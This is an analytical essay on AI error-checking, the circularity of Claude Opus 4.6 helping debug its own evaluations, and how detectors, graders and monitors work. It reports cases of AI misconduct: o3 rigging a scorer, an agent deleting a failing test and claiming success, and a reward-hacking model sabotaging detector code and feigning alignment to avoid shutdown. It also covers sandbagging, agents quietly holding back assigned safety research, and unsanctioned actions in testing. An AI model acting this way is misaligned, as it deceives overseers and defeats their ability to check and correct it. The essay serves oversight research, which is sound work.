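About eighteen months before the September 2026 paper, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, although Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have not yet run that test on all the newest models. Papers with exactly one error may be rare outside the benchmark. When Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on the 1,000 generated papers, it reported at least one error in every paper and a severe one in 842, according to a passage from The Economist that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

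A modest fall in recall makes a reviewer much less likely to find every bug in code that has several. If a reviewer has a 99% chance of finding each of five independent bugs, it finds all five 95% of the time. If the chance is 80% for each, it finds all five only about a third of the time. It therefore makes sense to fix the bugs the reviewer finds and then have it review the corrected code, which has fewer bugs to interfere with each other.

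### What 99% recall means for 1,000 files

Recall doesn't count false alarms, but precision and the false alarm rate do. These two measures are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of a reviewer's warnings that are correct, while the false alarm rate is the share of error-free files that the reviewer flags. A reviewer with a 10% false alarm rate can still be wrong in most of its warnings.

Suppose a project has 1,000 files, 20 of them faulty, and the reviewer has 99% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It flags 19.8 of the faulty files on average (0.99 × 20) and 98 of the sound ones (0.10 × 980). That makes about 118 flagged files, of which 17% are faulty. In general,

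precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π))

where r is the recall, a the false alarm rate and π the share of files that are faulty.

| Faulty files | Recall | False alarm rate | Flagged per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 118 | 17% |
| 2% | 83% | 10% | 115 | 14% |
| 2% | 99% | 1% | 30 | 67% |
| 27% | 99% | 10% | 340 | 79% |

Raising recall from 83% to 99%, roughly the improvement between February and July, finds about three more faulty files and barely changes the precision. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% saves someone from investigating 88 files that have no faults.

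The last row uses the share of wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues' agents submitted on hard engineering tasks. For everyday coding, 2% is a plausible rate for at least one kind of serious fault. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Honest mistakes would add to that rate.

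A reviewer with 17% precision can still save a lot of work. Someone who reads the 118 flagged files can skip the other 882, which contain 0.2 faulty files on average. But this works only if the 99% recall holds for real bugs. If recall on real bugs is 50%, ten of the 892 files that the reviewer passed are faulty. That rate of 1.1% is not much better than the 2% before review.

### Measuring false alarms

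*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. It reports that recall is now measurable but precision is not. Recall is easy to calculate because there is a list of the planted errors, but a warning about anything else may be false or may point to a real error that was already there. The models also reported errors that made no sense, and someone had to push back on them.

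An expert can judge the extra warnings one by one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an expert to measure precision, but the reviewer they tested was Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. A later model achieved the 99% recall, so the two results can't be combined in a calculation like the one above.

Another option is to include files that are known to be sound. In *FinVerBench* (2026), language models checked financial statements, some with planted errors. Seven of the 14 complete runs flagged every statement, so they had 100% recall but passed none of the clean ones. Flagging everything gives a precision of 59% on a sample with 62 faulty statements and 43 clean ones, which might look respectable, but only 2% on the project with 20 faulty files in 1,000.

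Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in that sample and raised no false alarms. But the sample had only 43 clean statements, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6.7%, which would mean about 66 false alarms among the 980 error-free files in the larger project.

Clean examples are also necessary when developers train a reviewer. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning and, in another version, for identifying a planted behaviour. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A later version that compared pairs of investigations was more robust, but they still had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false positives low. Asking a reviewer to "find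 the bugs in this file" may also encourage false positives, since the request implies that the file contains bugs.

Automated reviewers need a separate test for false approvals. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) presents a checker that tries to trace the numbers in an AI-written paper back to the project's files. Large result files contain so many numbers that a wrong number in the paper may match one of them by coincidence. The test therefore shifts values by 7 and counts how many of these decoys the checker would certify. Nobody has to label the decoys, because the checker shouldn't certify any of them.

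### False alarms in agent logs

Automated reviewers can also read logs of what an agent did. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on logs that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

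Some of the cases were easy. Every auditor flagged one in which OpenAI's o3 edited a function that the scorer also used, so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would give a score of 100%. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, produced by telling a model to do badly and then removing the instruction from its reasoning, so the 80% may not apply to a model that underperforms without being told to.

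A news report, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, appears to describe the same study. It gives figures of about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. If the false alarm rate was 5%, the 3,000 false alarms came from 60,000 logs without misbehaviour, so roughly 3% or 4% of all the logs must have contained misbehaviour. Precision will be lower where misbehaviour is rarer.

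Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects for the auditor's known error rates:

π = (q − a) / (r − a)

Here q is the share of logs or files that the auditor flags. In the project with 1,000 files, q is 11.8%, a is 10% and r is 99%, so the formula gives the correct answer of 2%.

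The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. It rises to 3.1% if the researcher assumes a rate of 9% instead of 10%, and falls to 0.9% if they assume 11%. Measuring a 10% false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 files known to be sound. This method is practical for a laboratory with millions of logs, but much less so for a team with 40 scripts.

### From economics papers to measurement code

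The 99% figure comes from economics papers. The closest evidence for machine learning code is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which describes 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, and the gap was about as large in both fields. A safety researcher who doesn't use the best model may therefore get a far worse reviewer.

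In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Chenhao Tan's group, which also built MechEvalAgent, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best reviewer configuration found 71.6% of them. A recall figure applies to a particular set of errors, and CRED used different errors and scoring, so the gap between 71.6% and CRED's 99% doesn't show that errors are easier to find in economics papers.

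Planted errors can also be too easy to find. The psychology benchmark needed deletions as well as inserted mistakes to produce good test errors. If someone changes only one sentence of a paper, the new sentence may contradict another passage, and the reviewer only has to notice the contradiction. Similarly, if someone changes "layer 12" to "layer 11" in a line of code but its comment still refers to layer 12, the error is much easier to spot than if the original programmer had confused the layers. Whoever plants the error should change the comment too.

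Results on real errors have been worse. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, tested models on 91 errors serious enough to cause corrections or retractions, and no model found more than about 21%. Around the same time, models found about 30% of CRED's errors. Both figures are now badly out of date.

In a small, more recent test, the economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Four papers are too few to establish a rate, and the experiment came out in June, before the first model reached 99% on CRED. Still, the result is a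 reason not to assume that a reviewer will find errors that specialists overlooked as well as it finds planted ones.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting each type of planted error by how often it occurs in a random sample of papers. Measuring those frequencies requires finding the real errors in the sample. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, but a count made this way will tend to leave out the types of mistake that GPT-5 fails to detect.

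A research team can find realistic errors in the history of its own code. It can undo old bug fixes one at a time, remove any comments that mention them, and see whether the reviewer finds the restored bugs. The sample is still biased towards bugs that somebody noticed, but people or models made them during real work.

### Slips, poor choices and missing steps

A coding slip usually leaves evidence in the code. If a script runs 1,000 requests but divides by 100, a reviewer can find the mismatch without knowing what the experiment is for.

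A poor experimental choice may leave no contradiction for a reviewer to find. Suppose a team measures how often a model gives in to harmful requests, but sends each request only once, while real users keep asking. The code does what its author intended. To object, the reviewer has to know that the team plans to use this rate as evidence that the model is safe in long conversations, and think of a better experiment.

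Missing steps are also hard to find, because there is no faulty line to look at. If nobody compared the judge model's verdicts with human labels, every line of the script can still be correct. The reviewer needs a list of what the script should contain, either from the specification or from experience with similar experiments.

Zhang gives an example from real coding sessions. An agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted one failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests. The code compiled and passed the automatic style checks. A reviewer would have had no reason to suspect a missing test from the finished files alone, but could have seen the deletion immediately by comparing them with the earlier version.

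### Limits of human review

Goodfire, whose critic agents review its research agents' work, considers human checking the bottleneck in this kind of research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) shows how quickly the amount of code can grow in commercial programming. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging for ordinary software, where users complain about broken features, but it is weak evidence about measurement code, because people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong.

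Automated reviewers can flag so many issues that someone has to go through a long list to find the few that would change a conclusion. The research-verification firm Refine used several leading models to check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, and a person then looked for serious errors. According to Cowen's quotation from The Economist, the exercise produced 4,158 flagged issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

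People may also stop taking the warnings seriously. At half an hour per file, checking the 118 flagged files in the earlier example would take 59 hours, 49 of them spent on files with nothing wrong. Someone who has just dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the eleventh warning too.

*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors. The study appeared in June 2026, so its teams used older models than the one that reached 99% in July. Toda is more optimistic and argues that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review. But Toda already knew that each paper contained an error, whereas reviewers normally don't know this.

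Deliberate flaws are even harder to find. In *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (April 2026), neither models nor people with AI help reliably found them in research code. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both AI auditors and groups of human auditors found only about half.

### What to give a reviewer

A written specification helps reviewers catch the errors that are hardest for them to find, because some missing steps become mismatches between the code and the specification. For example, if the specification requires the team to compare the judge with human labels on 100 replies, a reviewer can check whether the code does so. The specification should also state what conclusion the measurement will support, so that the reviewer has some basis for questioning the design. A person should write or at least approve the specification.

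The reviewer also needs the raw outputs, such as the model's replies, the judge's full verdicts and the logs of failed runs. The author's explanation can mislead the reviewer. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that the Anthropic monitor that accepted Claude's claims of a simulation flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. METR had similar trouble when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. According to Hall and Thompson, it spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the logs and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

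It seems best to show the reviewer any explanation only after it has written its findings. The explanation may then clear up some false alarms. A reviewer from another developer is also less likely to share the author's blind spots.

Finally, the reviewer should be able to rerun the code. MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers far less often when it could only read the code or the report. Similarly, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that 114 of 135 AI-generated papers in one study had integrity defects, and that the results highlight the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

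Rerunning published code is now practical on a large scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the code and data that accompany 4,452 economics articles. For 3,460 of them (about 78%), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix. A discrepancy can be as minor as a rounding difference, so this isn't an error rate. But a person can check each one by comparing a specific number with the published one, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether a reviewer's general criticism is fair.

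## Claude Opus 4.6 and the evaluation code it helped to debug

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The disclosure is a single paragraph in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which Anthropic reports the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic ran all of the card's evaluations itself except where the card names an outside tester, so a fault in that infrastructure could affect many of the published numbers.

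Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities. It thought this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on models for work that affects the integrity of an evaluation.

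The disclosure doesn't specify which evaluations Opus 4.6 worked on, how many changes it made or who reviewed them. These details matter because a change to a scorer can alter every result that depends on it, while repairing a download script is minor.

### Bugs without bad intentions

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's goals, and neither rules out silent bugs, which a model can introduce even if it has no goals of its own. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days after the card, defines sabotage broadly enough to include accidentally altering the results of safety research, but its main argument is also about whether the model has misaligned goals and could hide them.

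In internal testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, and deleted files by accident. Anthropic argues that such an unreliable model would struggle to hide a goal through many tests. That seems reasonable, but the same unreliability also makes the model more likely to leave an unintentional bug in a scorer.

According to Anthropic, most employees who used Claude Code were already automatically approving code changes and simple commands, such as running tests. Claude Code usually asks the user before it runs other commands, but this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nearly every command is harmless, so users stop being careful. A person had to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases, but those held only some of the research code.

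At least one published result for Opus 4.6 was probably wrong. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task while working on its main task. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

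The news made METR slightly less worried about SHADE-Arena and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments. METR does not report what the problems in SHADE-Arena were or whether Claude wrote the code. The problems made Opus 4.6 look better at sabotage than it probably was, while one would expect a model trying to appear safe to make itself look worse.

### How circular is the argument?

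Anthropic's statement that it found no dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on evaluations whose code the model helped to debug. A model with dangerous goals might have altered that code to hide them. How much this weakens the argument depends on how likely such a model would be to succeed.

Let g be the probability, before any testing, that the model has dangerous goals. Let d be the chance that a sound evaluation would expose them, and s the chance that a model with such goals could distort the evaluation enough to pass. If a model without dangerous goals always passes, then

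P(dangerous | nothing found) = gm / (gm + 1 − g), where m = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

Here m is the chance that a dangerous model passes, either because it distorts the evaluation or because a sound evaluation misses it. With the invented values g = 5% and d = 90%, the results are:

| Chance that a dangerous model distorts the evaluation (s) | Probability of dangerous goals after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
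| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

In the last row, passing the evaluation gives no information, so the probability stays at 5%. The argument is fully circular only in that case. But the evaluation can't show by itself that s is small, because a dangerous model that had distorted the evaluation would also pass.

Evidence that is outside the model's control helps even in the worst case, where s is 100%. If an independent test would catch half of all dangerous models, a pass on that test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 2.6%.

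The value of d is also uncertain. Anthropic has run known-answer tests of its auditing methods on models with planted misalignment. In one exercise, an automated audit identified the planted behaviour in seven of ten models. One of the three it missed was quietly doing worse at research, the behaviour most likely to corrupt a measurement. In other exercises, the audit rated all four subtly misaligned models as worse than normal ones, and a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it. Anthropic notes that these models were weaker than Opus 4.6 and that it had not repeated all the exercises with its newest tools.

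An assessment can also miss something important without any tampering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January break-in during the company's cybersecurity evaluations involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff discovered the break-in six months after publishing the system card. It is weak evidence of dangerous goals, because the prompt described a simulation, but better evidence that nobody was examining the transcripts of these evaluations closely enough.

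Anthropic's other reason is that its training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals, which is an argument that g is small. Most of the evidence for this comes from earlier models, so code that Opus 4.6 edited could not have affected it. Claude Opus 4.5 had been in wide use without showing warning signs, and Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar to it. METR was less sure of the similarity. After seeing private information about the changes in scale and training, it thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to give much assurance about Opus 4.6.

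### Evidence the model could not edit

Outside testers with their own code provide the most independent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and two private evaluators, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, all tested Opus 4.6 for the system card. Outside testing had already revealed a problem with Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not noticed. AISI discovered that the model sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons.

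Outside tests of Opus 4.6 gave mixed results. The model behaved deceptively in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, although it sometimes indicated that it thought it was playing a game. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but the comparison is rough because the two models ran on different infrastructure and METR did not check them in the same way. None of these results shows a dangerous hidden goal, but METR concluded that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse.

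Reports from Anthropic's staff are also largely independent of the evaluation code. Employees use new models for ordinary work and regularly report odd behaviour. An automated monitor built on Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of most users' Claude Code prompts. But Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably people report problems, and it had not tested the monitors from end to end. Employees are also less likely to report a silent bug in a scorer than a deleted file, because they may not notice it.

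Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6, partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought this work would probably have revealed dangerous goals that were active in many situations, but not goals that appear only in situations the researchers didn't study. A model can probably misreport its behaviour in conversation more easily than it can disguise its activations. But researchers need measurement code to read those activations, and if Claude agents write that code, interpretability also relies on Claude to help evaluate Claude.

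Limits on the model's ability are evidence that s is small, since a model can't carry out a deception that is too hard for it. The SHADE-Arena score seems to show such a limit, but Anthropic ran the evaluation itself, another model graded it, and staff read only a handful of the transcripts. The main evidence about the model's ability to work independently was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reports that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that three had originally considered this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which METR thought might have put pressure on them.

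METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's criticism. In its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the revised version, METR raised its agreement with the claim about training from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" but left the claim about hiding goals at "Uncertain".

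On this evidence, the system card's argument seems only partly circular, and there are decent independent reasons to think that Opus 4.6 did not deliberately distort its evaluations. But METR was least convinced by the claim that the model could not hide its goals, which is the part of the argument that would remove the circularity.

### Claude grading Claude

Opus 4.6's evaluations also relied on other Claude models as graders and monitors. One concern is collusion, in which a grader deliberately hides another model's bad behaviour. A grader may also miss a fault because it has the same one. The models are closely related because Opus 4.6 learned, early in its training, from transcripts that earlier models had produced, and those models had learned from still earlier ones.

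Anthropic replied that collusion was unlikely. Its alignment audit had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models as graders, not Opus 4.6. Staff had also spent tens of hours reading transcripts in the most important settings and had found few important failures that the graders missed. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores. This makes the check much stronger, because transcripts that a grader wrongly passed would rarely appear among those it flagged.

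Staff can read transcripts for tens of hours and still miss rare problems. Suppose they read 360 transcripts in 30 hours, at five minutes each, and chose 90 of them at random. If the grader overlooked serious misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, the random sample would contain no example about 40% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether models favour their own work. When told that they were grading their own outputs, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no favouritism, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount. In another test, Claude monitored a second copy of itself that was misbehaving, and Anthropic saw nothing concerning. But Opus 4.5 did most of the grading for that test, so a Claude model largely decided whether Claude had been too lenient towards its copy. METR objected that models can probably recognize such scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them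 much less informative.

In another check, Anthropic used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read the code for each of Opus 4.6's training tasks and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the task might encourage power-seeking. No task scored above 18, but METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Missing results like these are a common source of silent bugs, because a maximum or an average over the remaining tasks looks complete. Staff did a basic review of the missing tasks, which largely reassured METR, but METR still recommended using several different language models for important reviews like this one, with people checking the models' judgements.

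### Models that helped to build themselves

OpenAI made a similar disclosure in the same month but presented it as an achievement. When it announced GPT-5.3-Codex, it said its team had used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations. Diagnosing an evaluation can mean finding a real fault or explaining away a bad score, so the arguments about Opus 4.6 apply here too.

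METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR, an outside organization, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March. The pilot examined the risk that agents inside these companies might operate without permission, which is a broader subject than evaluation code.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The structure of the argument changed little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again bases its case against severe hidden misalignment on experience with earlier models, the nature of the training and the results of an alignment assessment. It acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.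 The report also includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". People can check any flaw the review identifies, but Claude's approval of an assessment of Claude models adds little assurance.

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that the "low" rating was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

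An argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. If so, models may soon be too capable for their mistakes and limitations to give much reassurance about the evaluations they work on.

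### Using a different author

A developer can reduce the circularity by not letting the new model work on its own evaluation code. The easiest substitute is an older model from the same family, and Anthropic used one for grading. The older model can't act on goals that first appeared in the new model, but it may have the same weaknesses.

A model from another developer is more independent. The main drawback is confidentiality, because a competitor's system would need access to the evaluation code and perhaps to replies from an unreleased model. There may also be legal obstacles. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid other companies from using Claude to develop competing frontier models, and it isn't obvious whether debugging evaluations would count. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers avoids sending anything to a competitor, but that model may be worse at debugging.

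Models from different developers still miss some of the same problems. Having another developer's model write the evaluation code therefore protects better against a model favouring itself than against a misunderstanding of what the evaluation should measure.

### Freezing the scoring code

The team can also finish the scoring code before the new model is ready, have a person review it, and then forbid changes without another human review. This is hard to do for all the code. If a model edits 300 files during an evaluation and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 100 hours, which a team close to a release is unlikely to spend. But if only 15 of the files contain parsers, scorers and statistics, reviewing those takes five hours.

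Freezing the code delays genuine fixes. For each proposed fix, the team can run the old and new code on saved replies and read every reply whose score changes. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require running the model again. The saved replies should come from both the previous model and the new one, because some faults appear only with the new model's style of answer. The parser that turned 8% into 3%, for instance, worked until the judge began adding explanations to its verdicts.

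Freezing the scorer does not protect against changes elsewhere in the evaluation code. If the new model edits the harness so that it truncates long replies, the scorer will correctly score incomplete replies. The reviewer therefore also needs to check any file that can change what reaches the scorer.

### Having outsiders rerun the evaluation

In the cheapest outside check, the developer shares the saved replies and an outside group writes its own scorer from the specification. This can reveal scoring errors but not faults in how the developer ran the model. A full rerun requires access to the model, more money and often several weeks.

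Companies already have outside organizations run some tests of ability. According to Anthropic, Artificial Analysis independently ran a test of professional work on Opus 4.6, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on its reasoning puzzles using private questions. Safety tests are harder to hand over because they may involve dangerous information or require the developer to switch off safeguards.

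AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI discovered and published this behaviour itself, which shows the value of outside testing. But the test also caused the harm, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. AISI has since ended that practice.

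Outsiders also need the freedom to publish. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in March and October, but it asked only for one minor point to be reworded in March and redacted nothing in October. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions anyway, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

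### Logging which model changed which file

Keeping a log takes the least effort of these remedies. For each change, the log records the file, the exact model version, the model's instructions and the person who approved the result. Version control software already stores much of this. If someone later finds a bug or learns that a model was misaligned, researchers can use the log to identify which results to rerun, though it doesn't prevent or detect errors.

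The log needs to cover more than merged code. A model can analyse results in a temporary script that nobody saves, and Anthropic acknowledges that research code reaches its main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code. The team should therefore store a copy of the script with every number it plans to publish. Such records could show whether Opus 4.6 had changed any scorers and, if so, whether the version Anthropic released had made the changes.

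## When models have weakened or held back safety research

Anthropic found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had distorted the evaluation code it helped debug. Other models have weakened or held back safety research, mostly in experiments that gave them a reason to do so. These cases help show which checks still work when a model deliberately writes code that produces a wrong result.

### A detector that found too little

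In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The training used real coding environments from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on the coding tasks. A pretrained model can predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

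The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do so. In one example, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it claimed to want to help people.

The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the study itself. According to Evoke Security (2025), the model sabotaged the code in 12% of runs, in a way that would make cheating harder to detect. Evoke Security interprets this as an attempt to keep the ability to cheat. The Decoder describes the resulting code as a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

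A weakened detector misses cases without producing an error. If a model cheats on 20% of tasks, a detector that catches 90% of the cases gives a rate of 18%, while one that catches 45% gives 9%.

At a rate of 12%, a single trial would probably have shown nothing wrong. A team would need 24 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one sabotaged tool, and would still have to recognize it as faulty.

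### Giving the model permission to cheat

Anthropic first tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to behave well. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when programming. A research team that judged the model by talking to it could therefore end up relying on code it shouldn't trust.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The Decoder reports that models trained this way showed far less misalignment, while those given strict warnings against cheating showed far more. The theory is that a model that regards cheating as permitted doesn't learn to associate it with deception and sabotage. But inoculation isn't meant to stop cheating, so an inoculated model might still write a scorer that passes its tests without measuring the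 right thing.

The 12% figure comes from a model that the researchers had given hints about cheating and trained where cheating earned rewards, so it does not estimate how often released models sabotage research. When Anthropic trains models for release, it tries to prevent cheating and uses inoculation as a backstop for any cheating it fails to prevent. The study shows that rewarding a model for cheating at programming can be enough to make it sabotage research, even if nobody trains it to sabotage.

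### Agents that stopped looking for new methods

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a case from real research in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to a monitor but makes a model misaligned. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary posted on the blog yage.ai, explains that the agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scorer. The researchers rarely interacted with the agents and mostly followed the work through the scores, datasets and summaries.

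One agent became concerned that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the explanation in the notebook.

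The scorer may have worked as intended. It rated datasets, and the agents were still submitting datasets that scored well. But the team could still have drawn a false conclusion from the project as a whole. If several agents are assigned to search for three days and find no new techniques, a researcher may infer that new techniques are hard to find, when the agents had not been looking for them.

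Anthropic calls this a partial refusal of safety work. Thezvi sympathizes with the agents because the techniques they were supposed to invent could do harm, and sees a failure of process rather than of alignment. On this view, Claude should be free to refuse such a task but should say so. The agents did write down their decision, which a model trying to deceive the researchers probably wouldn't do.

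Anthropic's concern applies whatever the agents' motive was. Agents held back effort on safety research, the researchers didn't notice immediately, and the behaviour spread from one agent to others. Finding the cause would have been much harder if the agents hadn't recorded their reasons.

The Risk Report argues elsewhere that severe delays would be apparent at the project level. This case partly supports that argument, because slow progress prompted someone to look. But people can only recognize slow progress if they know roughly how fast the work should go, which is often unclear in research on a new question. In this case, they probably wouldn't have noticed a 10% slowdown.

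### Tests of released models

The Opus 4.6 system card describes a test similar to the November experiment. Anthropic asked models to write a classifier for use inside the company, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. The scenario also implied that each flag would cost the company money. A model could write the classifier as asked, refuse, or pretend to comply and write one that flagged too little.

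Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never sabotaged the classifier, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic describes the scenario as somewhat leading and contrived, so models may have behaved well because they recognized it as a test.

To get more realistic evidence, Anthropic took a random sample of 9,000 requests that its employees had made to Claude Code and ran them again with Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage. When a test finds no cases in n independent requests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

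3 / (n × r)

where r is the share of sabotage that the test would recognize. If r is 100%, the limit is one request in 3,000. If r is 50%, the limit is one in 1,500, or up to about 670 acts of sabotage in a million requests. The replay also says little about a model that waits for an unusual opportunity, because a random sample of ordinary requests may not contain one.

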